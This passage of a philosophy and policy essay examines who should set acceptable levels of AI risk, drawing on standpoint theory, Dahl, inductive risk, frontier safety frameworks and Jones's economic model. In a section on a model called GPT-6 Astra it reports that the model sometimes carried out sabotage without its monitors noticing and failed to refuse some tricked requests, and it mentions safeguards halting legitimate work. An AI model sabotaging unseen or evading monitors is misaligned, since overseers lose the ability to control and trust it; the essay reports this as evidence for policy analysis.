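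A more recent case did involve machine learning. In 2025 reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described how Amsterdam had tried to build a fair system for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates opposed it. City staff found that an early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people, and adjusted it. In a live trial, the adjusted version was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead, and it did no better than human caseworkers, so the city dropped it. The council had been right to distrust the system. But anyone who knew how officials had treated migrants would have expected it to be biased against migrants, and the city had to measure its results to find the actual bias.

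### Who decides what counts as an AI risk

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published an editorial in *Science* called "AI safety on whose terms?" Lazar describes it in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as an argument against a narrow technical approach. He and Nelson wanted researchers to study AI systems together with the institutions that build and use them, which they call a sociotechnical approach. Robodebt shows why this might matter. An engineer who tested only the software would have found that it divided by 26 correctly, but the harm came from the decision to use averages as evidence and to make recipients disprove the debts.

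Lazar and Nelson also argued that no group of experts should decide alone which risks count and which values a safe system should serve. Standpoint theory supports this only in part, because seeing a risk more clearly doesn't give people a right to decide about it. It does give a reason to think that experts will overlook some risks and values. Van Bouwel's *Strengthening the epistemic case against epistocracy and for democracy* gives a medical example. French scientists told the parents of children with muscular dystrophy that little could be done, because nobody yet understood the causes. The parents replied that a great deal could be done to lengthen and improve their children's lives. They founded an association in which a board of parents directs the research and the scientists advise, which is the reverse of expert rule. The scientists had concentrated on what caused the disease and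 missed a question that was obvious to anyone looking after a sick child, though they had made no factual error.

Lazar later helped organise a November 2023 meeting at Stanford that brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, noted afterwards that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, which may have important knowledge. It did not specify what those groups should do.

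Others object to stretching the word "safety" so far. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, the investor Mike Solana calls it "totally absurd" to confuse threats to civilisation with complaints about who appears in AI-generated pictures. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, was wary for a different reason, noting that Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, had included harms to individuals and communities under AI safety but still tied policy to "safe AI" in her speech. Solana is right that these are different dangers, and a researcher who treats them as one will estimate both badly. But how much money and attention each deserves is a distributive trade-off, which separating them doesn't settle.

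Anthropic's 2026 draft bill lists only biological weapons, cyberattacks and escaped models as dangers. An AI version of the Australian scheme that produced false debts would therefore not qualify, even though those debts added up to more than the bill's US$1 billion threshold for damage. There are sensible reasons for a narrow list, since a government can refund money and other laws cover welfare. But welfare recipients listing the dangers of AI would probably start with different ones.

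Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, make a similar complaint about the researchers who study human extinction. They argue that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach", which combines the beliefs that enhanced or digital successors to humans could live far better lives than ours, that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. These beliefs affect what counts as a risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe to include the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which on his account includes failing to reach technological maturity. A billion years of sustainable and fair human life without much new technology would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree.

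Their direct evidence on this is thin. They cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of whom were men, with a median age in the early thirties. The survey covers only people who joined, so it can't show how many others share the ideas. They acknowledge that nobody knows what the wider population thinks. It is also normal for people with unusual interests to found a small research field.

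Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a better argument about recommendations in the later version of their text. They point out that the philosopher Toby Ord considers AI the largest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years, yet recommends research into safe forms of advanced AI rather than delaying or stopping its development. That makes sense to someone who thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe, but a person who doesn't think so could accept all of Ord's probabilities and ask why nobody is proposing to stop AI development.

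Cremer and Kemp want panels of ordinary citizens to deliberate on such policies and approve them. They want the decision-makers to resemble humanity and to think in varied ways, and they cite work by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page in which diverse groups solve problems more accurately than groups of abler but similar members. This isn't really a standpoint argument, because they never claim that disadvantaged people see the danger of extinction more clearly. A standpoint theorist would instead look for the specific people whose position lets them notice a particular thing.

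### Estimating the chance of losing control

A person's position in society probably doesn't help much in estimating the chance that humans lose control of an advanced AI system. Wylie claims an advantage only for particular problems. A welfare recipient learns nothing from her experience about whether a model would hide its aims during a test.

The estimate also depends on how the company treats warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers put the chance that a new system tries to evade its controls at 1 in 100, and that the worst happens only if the company also misses or ignores the warning signs. If its managers ignore 1 warning in 20, the combined chance is 1 in 2,000. If they ignore half, it is 1 in 200, ten times higher. People who have spent months telling an institution that its software is wrong know something about how managers treat warnings. Their experience is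 only a loose guide, because an AI company facing the loss of its own system doesn't share a welfare department's motive to ignore complaints about the false debts it collects.

Insiders, such as contractors who test the models and junior safety researchers whose managers overrule them, are probably best placed to judge how AI companies treat warnings. Like the servants in Collins's work, they are close to the people in charge but have little power over them. They may also be well paid and technically trained, so their insight comes from their position in the company rather than from general disadvantage. For the risk of losing control of AI, then, standpoint theory is mainly a reason to protect whistleblowers and ask junior staff what they have seen.

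A danger that threatens everybody is also a problem for standpoint theory. Standpoints belong to positions in a hierarchy, and extinction would kill the people at the top along with everyone else. The roughly 8 billion people outside the AI companies have too little experience in common to produce a shared understanding, even if they are all counted as sharing a position.

Physicists faced a similar problem in 2000, when some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in New York could create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. One team calculated from astronomical data that the chance was below 1 in 50 million, and there were theoretical reasons to think it was far smaller. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that this upper limit was less reassuring than it sounded. With 6 billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million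 chance of killing them all is an expected loss of 120 lives. He complained that scientists picked by those in charge of the experiments were in effect deciding how much risk was acceptable, and that their criteria might not match those of the public or even of risk specialists. A lower position in society gave nobody better knowledge of the collider. Like the shoe argument, Kent's complaint depends on separating the risk estimate from the acceptance threshold (the level of risk above which an activity is to be stopped or changed).

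### Deferring to whoever is in the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts that people's positions shape what they know, but in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020) he criticises how people with influence often defer to whichever member of a disadvantaged group happens to be present. The members who get into a seminar or onto a government panel are usually among the better educated and better connected. If an AI company in San Francisco asks a Nigerian software engineer on its advisory board to speak for Nigerians, it will learn what a software engineer thinks without hearing from the people in Lagos who label its training data for a few dollars a day.

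Táíwò also doubts that suffering teaches people much by itself. Standpoint theorists largely agree. The philosopher Rachel Fraser says in Persuasion's *You Just Won't Understand* that academics in the field are acutely aware of how disadvantage damages people's knowledge.

He prefers the example of Flint, Michigan, where residents began complaining about their tap water in 2014 and officials told them it was safe. The residents worked with scientists from Virginia Tech to sample their own taps and proved that the water contained lead. Deference would have done little for them, since they needed evidence and new pipes. This objection applies more to deference than to Wylie's theses, which already require reflection and allow for error. For AI, it suggests that a panel should find the people who deal with a system every day, pay them for their time, and give them analysts who can test what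 they suspect.

The philosopher Lidal Dror concludes that oppressed people tend to know more about their oppression because they have more relevant experience and a stronger motive to understand it. He thinks a privileged person could usually learn the same things, so the privileged are often to blame for their ignorance. He makes an exception for claims whose truth depends on what an experience feels like. If he is right, a defender of expert rule has a simple answer to standpoint theory, which is to educate the panel. For example, an AI researcher could spend a year helping people appeal against automated decisions.

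Few researchers will do that, however, and a panel has to decide whom to question before it knows who has noticed what. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* replies to Dror that oppression can be a reason to seek evidence from the oppressed even if it is an imperfect guide to who knows more. Suppose 30% of the people subject to a system and 5% of everyone else have noticed a certain fault. A panel that questions ten people at random has about a 3% chance of missing the fault if it draws them from the first group, and about a 60% chance if it draws them from the second.

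Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, ask whether oppressed people's emotions might also give them an epistemic advantage. If anger can draw someone's attention to an injustice, a researcher who has read all the files but does not feel that anger could still overlook it.

Disadvantaged people also disagree with each other. If an automated system paid 800 of 1,000 welfare recipients a week earlier and wrongly cut off 30, most of the 1,000 might want to keep it. The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright defines a group's standpoint as the view that would win a hypothetical vote among the people who are both affected and marginalised, so he would treat the majority's opinion as the standpoint here. He distrusts the idea that people must achieve a standpoint through reflection, because academics can then dismiss anyone who disagrees with them as not having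 reflected enough.

One problem with Bright's definition is that the majority may not know why the system cut off the 30. A traditional theorist can answer Bright's worry by saying that a standpoint includes an explanation of how something works, which outsiders can check, as they could check the Australian debts against payslips. This answer works well when a formula is faulty. But recipients who understand the system equally well may still disagree about whether paying 800 people earlier is worth wrongly cutting off 30, and reflecting on their position in society doesn't reveal a correct answer.

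### Biases that nobody can identify

Estlund has a different objection to rule by the educated, which he calls the demographic objection. He grants that a population tends to govern itself more wisely if more of its members are well educated. But it doesn't follow that its educated members should have more power than the rest, because they may differ in other ways that cancel out the benefit of their education. For example, if the people who sought education were already more racist than others, giving them extra votes could make decisions worse.

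One could try to correct for this by drawing a sample of educated people with the right proportions of each race, class and sex. Estlund answers that some biases are almost impossible to measure, and that others may exist that nobody has thought of. He invents a case in which highly educated people are, for complicated reasons, more sexually frustrated than others and so govern with an irrational puritanism, which nobody would think to correct for. He argues that the history of privileged rule makes it reasonable to suspect such a bias, though he doesn't claim that one exists. He also argues that nobody should hold power on grounds that reasonable people can reject.

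The same suspicion applies to a panel on AI. The organisers could balance it by sex, nationality and family background, but its members would still be people who chose to spend years working on AI. They may find the technology more exciting or more frightening than most people do, and nobody knows how much either feeling would affect the level of risk they consider acceptable.

Standpoint theorists say that some people know some things better than others do, whereas Estlund says that no group can show, to the satisfaction of every reasonable person, that it would judge better overall. He includes victims of injustice, whose experience may give them insight into what justice requires but may also have harmed them in ways that make their judgment worse. He would therefore reject extra votes for welfare recipients on the same grounds as extra votes for engineers, though either group could still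 give evidence.

Brennan replied to the demographic objection in *Against Democracy*. He argued that it assumes people vote for their own interests, whereas political scientists have found that they mostly vote for what they believe is good for the country. He added that voters who know little about politics often support policies that hurt them. His simulated oracle, which estimates what people would want if they were better informed, adjusts for race, sex and income.

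The point about motives doesn't answer Estlund, who assumes from the start that the rulers mean well. An official who sincerely wants to treat casual workers fairly can still forget that their pay arrives irregularly. Brennan's argument about political ignorance is more persuasive, at least when the question is what a tariff will do to prices, but it is less so when people know the relevant facts from their own lives, as the kitchen hand did. The statistical adjustment still misses whatever the form leaves out.

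Brennan could also say that unproven suspicions count equally against every arrangement, including democracy. But a group drawn by lot matches the population on average in every trait, including those nobody has thought to measure, while a group chosen for its expertise also has whatever other traits tend to go with expertise. A lottery can't remove a bias that most of the population shares, such as a tendency to dismiss dangers that have never occurred. A suspected bias may also be small compared with a large and easily demonstrated gap in technical knowledge. The demographic objection is therefore weakest when experts predict how a model will behave in a test, since anyone can compare the prediction with the result. It is much stronger when they choose how much risk is acceptable, because no later result can prove that choice right.

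## How far technical findings settle a decision about AI risk

Robert Dahl thought nuclear weapons were probably the strongest case for rule by experts, since few subjects are as complicated and no other mistake could kill so many people. He still argued against expert rule in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) and in *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture based on the book that he gave in Chile.

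Dahl called rule by experts "guardianship", after the guardians who rule in Plato's *Republic*. Guardians would need what Dahl called moral knowledge (which ends are worth pursuing) and instrumental knowledge (how to achieve them). They would also need the will to serve the public rather than themselves.

American nuclear planners had plenty of instrumental knowledge, but they also had to decide whether to threaten a war it would be wrong to fight, what to target, whether to retaliate after their own cities were destroyed, and when to surrender. Dahl saw no reason to think the planners were better than other people at answering such questions, and he suspected that specialised work might even dull their moral sense.

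One of Dahl's examples compares two strategies. The first offers a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill nearly everyone in the United States. The second makes war more likely, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population. Dahl gave no figures, so suppose the chance of war is 10% under the first strategy and 40% under the second. With the 240 million Americans of 1985, the expected number of deaths is about 24 million either way. More research could correct these figures, but no expertise can show whether a 10% chance of losing nearly everyone is better or worse than a 40% chance of losing a quarter of the population.

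Dahl also doubted that experts were as good at the instrumental part as they believed. The United States fitted its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a separate target. The Soviet Union did the same, and arms control became harder, as critics using little more than common sense had predicted. As late as 1982, the American centre responsible for warning of an attack had no reliable emergency power supply. But Dahl picked these cases with hindsight, and ordinary citizens would hardly have noticed the problem with the power supply. The cases are better evidence for outside scrutiny of experts than for putting the public in charge of the technical work.

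Dahl's argument is also aimed only at guardians who hold power permanently, so that the people can get it back only by revolution. A legislature that set up an AI panel could abolish it, and Dahl treated delegated power of that kind as a different and lesser problem. So he gives no reason to forbid such a panel, but he gives the legislature a reason to tell it how much risk to accept. Even then, people abroad who are affected by the decision would have no say. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* raises this objection about every state with nuclear weapons.

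### How much evidence is enough

Dahl's distinction leaves factual questions to the experts. But some philosophers of science argue that scientists need value judgments even to establish the facts. Richard Rudner made this argument in 1953, Carl Hempel later named it the argument from inductive risk, and Heather Douglas has developed it since 2000.

Fjørtoft (2023) explains in *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions* that no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist may accept a false hypothesis or reject a true one. Either mistake can harm people who act on the result. To decide whether the evidence is strong enough, the scientist therefore has to judge how bad each mistake would be, and she can't determine that from the evidence. In Rudner's example, we want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch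 of belt buckles has no defects.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company has just built an AI system, and 100 of every 1,000 systems like it are dangerous. A safety test catches 90 of those 100 and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 safe systems and passes the other 810. The company's system passes. Since 10 of the 820 systems that pass are dangerous, the chance that this one is dangerous is 1 in 82.

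Everyone involved can accept that figure and still disagree about what to do. If we count the harm of needlessly delaying a safe system as 1, and a missed danger is 20 times as bad, releasing the system has an expected harm of 20/82, or about 0.24, and delaying it has an expected harm of 81/82, or about 0.99, so the company should release it. If a missed danger is 500 times as bad, the expected harm of release rises to about 6.1, and the company should wait. The two choices are equally good when a missed danger is 81 times as bad as a needless delay. In general, if *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous, release is better when a missed danger is less than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as a needless delay.

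More testing can satisfy the person who thinks a missed danger is 500 times as bad. Suppose the company runs a second test with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first test's. Of the 820 systems that passed the first test, 1 dangerous system and 729 safe ones would pass the second. A system that passes both tests has a 1 in 730 chance of being dangerous, which is low enough for this person too. The two people needed different amounts of evidence, though neither had misread the results.

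Engineers make a similar choice when they design the test. Most tests produce a score, and someone has to decide what score counts as dangerous. A stricter cut-off misses fewer dangerous systems but raises more false alarms. Fjørtoft makes the same point about statistical significance. Many researchers accept a result if, with no real effect, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing one at least as strong. The 5% is a convention, and no observation supports it over 1% or 10%.

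Fjørtoft applies the argument to unelected bodies such as central banks and regulators. He thinks such a body needs more democratic input into its values as its conclusions become more uncertain and its mistakes more serious. A panel that checked the spelling on warning labels could safely work alone. On his view, a panel on advanced AI would need a great deal of public input, because its judgments would be very uncertain and have very serious consequences.

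### Reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He added that people use one finding for many purposes, so scientists have no single set of consequences to weigh if they are wrong. In the example, the engineers would report only the 1 in 82 figure. A hospital and a video game studio could then use that report to reach different decisions about the same system.

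Gregor Betz defended a version of this reply in 2013. He argued that scientists can make their claims cautious enough that nobody could reasonably doubt them, for instance by giving a range or by saying only that something is possible. If the chance of a wrong claim is negligible, scientists don't need to consider the consequences of an error.

But to reach the figure of 1 in 82, the engineers had to accept that 100 in every 1,000 similar systems are dangerous, which meant deciding which systems count as similar, and that the test catches 90% of the dangerous ones. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who announces a probability accepts the claim that the probability has that value. Betz could tell the engineers to give a range instead. But if they are sure only that the chance lies between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5, that range gives little help to someone who has to decide by Friday. In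 choosing how far to narrow it, the engineers have to weigh the risk of error against the usefulness of the report.

Douglas found such choices in ordinary laboratory work. Three sets of pathologists, in 1978, 1980 and 1990, examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin, an industrial poison, and counted different numbers of tumours. Some growths were borderline, and counting them as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out. Any probability calculated from the counts depends on that choice.

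Scientists also have to choose their categories. Cairns describes how the World Health Organization handled swine flu in 2009 in *The WHO and the 'Whose Values?' Problem*. The organization's guidelines had described a pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". It dropped that part in May 2009 and declared swine flu a pandemic in June. The declaration was meant to set off many countries' pandemic plans, but the disease turned out to be mild. The director-general made the declaration with advice from a committee of 15 experts who met in private. The assembly of the organization's 194 member states had met in May without discussing the definition. Measuring the virus could not have settled whether a mild but widespread disease should count as a pandemic, because that depended on how bad it would be to do too little compared with doing too much.

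Philosophers have made several proposals about whose values scientists should use. Andrew Schroeder wants scientists to use the values that most of the public would hold if well informed, and thinks they can often find these in existing data. Zeynep Pamuk prefers "science courts", in which a jury of citizens hears opposing experts and then decides. Cairns worries that scientists would get little research done if they had to consult the public about every judgment. He suggests that the public should have a say over the categories and scientists should decide whether a particular case fits one, much as a legislature writes the law and a judge applies it.

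Jeffrey and Betz are still right about most of what a decision-maker needs. An engineer who reports 1 in 82, and says how she chose the comparison systems, leaves far more of the decision open than one who reports only that the system is safe. Other experts can also usually check and redo the choices inside her estimate more easily. A panel on AI should therefore report probabilities where it can, but shouldn't claim that its estimates contain no value judgments.

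### Where acceptance thresholds come from

British nuclear regulators use explicit numbers for the acceptance threshold. They treat a nearby resident's risk of death from accidents at a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 a year. Between those figures, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further improvements would cost grossly more than they are worth.

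The regulators set these figures partly by comparison with risks that people already ran. When they published their reasoning for public comment in 1988, a British person's yearly chance of dying in a road accident was roughly 1 in 10,000. The road risk is a fact, but it is a value judgment that exposing a power station's neighbours to the same risk is acceptable. Someone could object that people choose to drive and benefit from it, while nobody asked the neighbours about the reactor.

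The figures wouldn't transfer easily to AI. A nuclear plant has perhaps thousands of near neighbours. If an AI system gave each of the world's 8 billion people a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every year, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year, and even the "broadly acceptable" level would mean 8,000. British regulators partly address this with a separate, stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 people or more. Aviation is another possible starting point, since survey respondents often want AI to be about as safe as flying.

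AI developers mostly don't set a threshold of this kind. Most triggers in their safety frameworks are capabilities, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. This is reasonable because engineers can test what a model can do far more easily than they can calculate how many people it will kill. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds for now, but use explicit limits on risk to help set those thresholds.

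In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. One group of criteria covers whether a company has defined the most risk it is willing to accept. Meta scored 22% on that group, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, and every other company below 10%. No company had set a limit that combined severity and probability, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

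One criterion was whether the company had consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators about its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 10% and the other 11 companies scored zero.

SaferAI, the researchers' own organisation, produced these scores using criteria from one of its earlier papers. It also helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its framework. The researchers scored the companies' written frameworks rather than their practices, and Anthropic has since replaced the version they read. Someone who thinks numerical limits on AI risk are false precision would weight the criteria differently. But the finding that no framework combines a severity with a probability hardly depends on the weights, and readers can check it against the frameworks.

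A company without a stated risk limit still accepts some level of risk. As Stelling and colleagues point out, it sets that level through the safeguards it chooses, which makes the level harder for outsiders to question. OpenAI and Anthropic also had clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Under such a clause, the acceptable risk can rise without anyone deciding that it should.

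EU legislators made some of the decisions themselves. In the AI Act they banned certain practices, including social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour and then treats them worse in unrelated parts of their lives. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 9 requires the provider to reduce the dangers until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this. Since the provider runs the risk management process, it judges first, and a regulator may disagree later. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in the details, so committees of specialists whom few voters have heard of will make part of the decision.

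Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models come under different rules, which they can meet by signing a code of practice. A developer that signs must write down and justify its own criteria for accepting a risk, and send its framework to the EU's AI Office. This is more open than a purely voluntary framework, and a public body can challenge the criteria. But the company still proposes how much risk is acceptable, and neither the Act nor the code contains a figure like the British 1 in 10,000.

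### A finding and a decision about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 illustrates the difference between a technical finding and a decision about risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

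On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model Astra was Critical. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It did this before it knew whether Astra was Critical, so it had already judged that losing some time would be a smaller mistake than continuing to work on a dangerous model without protection.

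On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. In a trial led by experts, it took control of a computer through a well-protected web browser. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system. Another laboratory could repeat these tests and find that OpenAI was wrong. Deciding how many systems count as "many" still takes some judgment, but the test results are direct evidence about whether Astra is Critical.

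In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and that it would release the model. At first, only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions. The finding alone didn't require this plan. Someone who accepted every test result could have kept the model inside the company, or given the full version to everyone who defends a computer network, reasoning that attackers would soon have similar tools.

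In a set of attempts to trick it, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 41% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further filters for requests that the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that when testers told Astra to try sabotage, it could sometimes carry it out without its monitors noticing. Results of this kind can't show that 8.5% is low enough, or that the monitors are good enough, because "sufficiently" has no number attached.

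Stronger safeguards also stop more harmless work. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warns that the system may halt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. A small firm that leaves Astra working on its accounts overnight may find in the morning that the job stopped partway through. The same safeguards may protect a hospital that runs old software. OpenAI can measure how often each happens, but it can't measure how much lost work a safer hospital justifies.

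OpenAI could reply that it had settled its values in advance. It defined Critical long before Astra existed, which made it harder to change the definition once a valuable product met it. Cairns's comparison with legislatures and judges suggests that this order is sensible, but OpenAI both set the rules and applied them. Its framework tracks a danger only if the harm would be severe, new, measurable, plausible, and either immediate or impossible to put right. These criteria exclude wrongful debts, as Anthropic's draft bill does, and also a gradual loss of jobs. A group of the company's own safety specialists advises on safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its recommendations, under the oversight of a board committee.

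### What values can't settle

The probabilities are still not a matter of opinion. A chief executive's eagerness to release a system can't lower a risk of 1 in 82 to 1 in 1,000, and a parent's worry can't raise it to 1 in 2. Douglas, too, insists that values may help a scientist decide whether the evidence is strong enough but must never replace evidence. An engineer can properly demand a second test because a mistake would be terrible, but she can't properly delete a failed test because the launch is next week.

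Evidence can also be strong enough that people with very different values should make the same choice. If the invented system had failed its test, the chance that it was dangerous would have been 1 in 2, because 90 of the 180 systems that fail are dangerous. Releasing it would then make sense only to someone who thought a missed danger was less bad than a needless delay, and hardly anyone thinks that. In other cases, one option is better in some respect and worse in none. If two safeguards cost the same and interrupt the same amount of legitimate work, but one refuses 91.5% of forbidden requests and the other refuses 59%, nobody needs to consult the public before choosing the first. Similarly, nobody had reason to prefer a nuclear warning centre without a reliable emergency power supply, whatever their values.

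So the objection to expert rule is strongest for decisions between these extremes. Some economic models suggest there are many such decisions, since changing only how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer can greatly change how much AI risk is worth taking in those models.

Experts also disagree about how large the risk is. In a Forecasting Research Institute project published in 2024, 22 people who disagreed about AI spent eight weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments. The worried group, all specialists in the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with strong records on other questions, put it at 0.12%. Weeks of careful argument between well-informed people thus left their estimates more than 150 times apart. The groups were small, and the organisers chose people because they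 disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how opinion is spread among experts in general.

A gap that large can matter as much as any difference in values. Suppose someone thinks a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as giving up a certain AI project for nothing, and each group's figure is the chance that this one project causes it. Under the rule from the safety test, she should oppose the project if her ratio is above 4 on the worried group's estimate, or above about 830 on the sceptics'. Her ratio of 100 falls between the two, so she should oppose the project if the worried group is right and support it if the sceptics are. Knowing her own values perfectly doesn't tell her which group to believe.

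A defender of expert rule has to say which experts should rule, and whoever picks the panel may in effect pick the answer. But the people affected have no better way of estimating the chance of catastrophe, and they may be worse at judging arguments about it. Dahl cited a review that found that experts in many fields predict the future little better than anyone else. If that holds for AI, it weakens the experts' claim to rule but doesn't strengthen the public's.

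Dahl also noted that experts can be as inconsistent about risk as anyone. He borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and another has a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first programme, but when the psychologists described the same options in different words, most chose the second. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. Dahl used this against guardians who claim to be unusually rational, but it is equally a reason to be wary of accepting the public's first answer about how much risk it will tolerate.

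### Citizens choose the aims, experts choose the means

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano has proposed a division of labour that would respect both kinds of knowledge. Citizens choose society's aims, including roughly how much of one aim to give up for another, and experts and officials work out how to achieve them. Christiano adds that policies should not rest on claims that the relevant experts reject, though politicians may choose between experts' views where the experts disagree. A government could then act on either the 20% estimate or the 0.12% one, but not on the belief that computers can't be hacked.

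Fjørtoft quotes Pamuk, who describes a similar division between politicians and officials as the "dominant twentieth-century solution to the problem of expertise". Robin Hanson's futarchy is another version, in which people vote on goals and bet on which policies will achieve them. Britain applies the same division to interest rates. The government tells the Bank of England to aim for 2% inflation, and the bank's specialists decide what interest rate will achieve it. One reason to leave this to specialists is that a politician may be tempted to cut rates before an election and let prices rise afterwards. A government might similarly be tempted to approve a risky AI system that promised a quick rise in growth, so there is a case for taking the decision away from the government once the aim is set.

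The aim is much harder to set for AI than for inflation. A legislature could tell a panel to keep the chance of a major AI-caused cyberattack below some figure. The panel could meet that target by making models refuse all questions about computer security, by reading every user's conversations, or by delaying new models for two years. The first would hurt the people who defend networks, the second would reduce everyone's privacy, and the third would postpone whatever good the models might do. All three count as means, but they burden different people in different ways, and the legislature may not have mentioned privacy because it didn't know that privacy would be at stake.

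Inductive risk creates the same difficulty within the technical work. Before the panel can report that the target has been met, it has to decide how many tests are enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Citizens could say in their instructions how bad an error would be, but they can't foresee every test. People also often find out what they want only when they see what they would have to give up for it. Voters who ask for "very safe" AI may mean something different if safety requires giving up ten years of medical research than if it only interrupts a few tasks.

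Christiano's division can survive these objections if the panel can also return questions to the legislature. A panel that found it could meet its target only by reading private conversations would explain the choice to the legislature and wait for an answer. It could settle smaller matters itself, such as which of two equally costly filters to use. Fjørtoft's rule gives a rough guide, which is to return questions where the panel is very unsure and a mistake would be serious. The panel would still have to recognise such questions, and its members might not see that a choice between two technical methods would matter a great deal to somebody else.

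## Economic models in which only the values change

A panel that refers questions of value back to the public needs to know which of those questions would change its decision. It can find out by building a model, fixing every technical figure and varying only the values. The Stanford economist Charles Jones did this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that he later turned into a journal article (2024). He asked how long people should keep using a technology that makes them much richer but might kill them all.

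### Jones's stopping rule

Consumption is the value of the goods and services a person uses in a year. In Jones's main example, using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, about five times the growth Americans are used to. Each year of use also carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones deliberately chose a growth rate favorable to AI, and he admits that he made up the 1% figure.

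To compare the two, he needs a value for a year of life. Economists often value the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million, based on what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. If she has 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption.

Suppose people are deciding whether to run AI for one more year. Doing so would raise their consumption by 10% in every later year, but it carries a 1% chance of killing them. If they value a year of life at six times a year's consumption, the expected loss is 6% of consumption in each later year. The gain is larger, so they should go on. The length of the future doesn't affect this comparison, because both the gain and the loss recur every year. But as people get richer, extra money matters less to them, and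 they would give up more of it to stay alive. Once they value a year of life at more than ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss exceeds the gain, and they should stop.

In Jones's notation, *c* is consumption, *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption, *g* is the growth rate and δ (delta) is the yearly risk of extinction. People should stop when

*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ.

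How soon they reach that point depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. When a woman's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to her if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. Jones uses a standard formula for how good a year of life is at each level of consumption:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or *ū* + ln *c* if γ = 1.

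The constant *ū* sets the value of being alive relative to being dead, which counts as zero. Jones calculates *v*(*c*) by dividing *u*(*c*) by consumption times the value of an extra unit of consumption. The result is *ū* + ln *c* if γ is 1, and *ūc*^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1) if γ is greater than 1. He sets today's average American consumption to 1 and, for every γ, chooses *ū* so that a year of life is worth six times consumption today.

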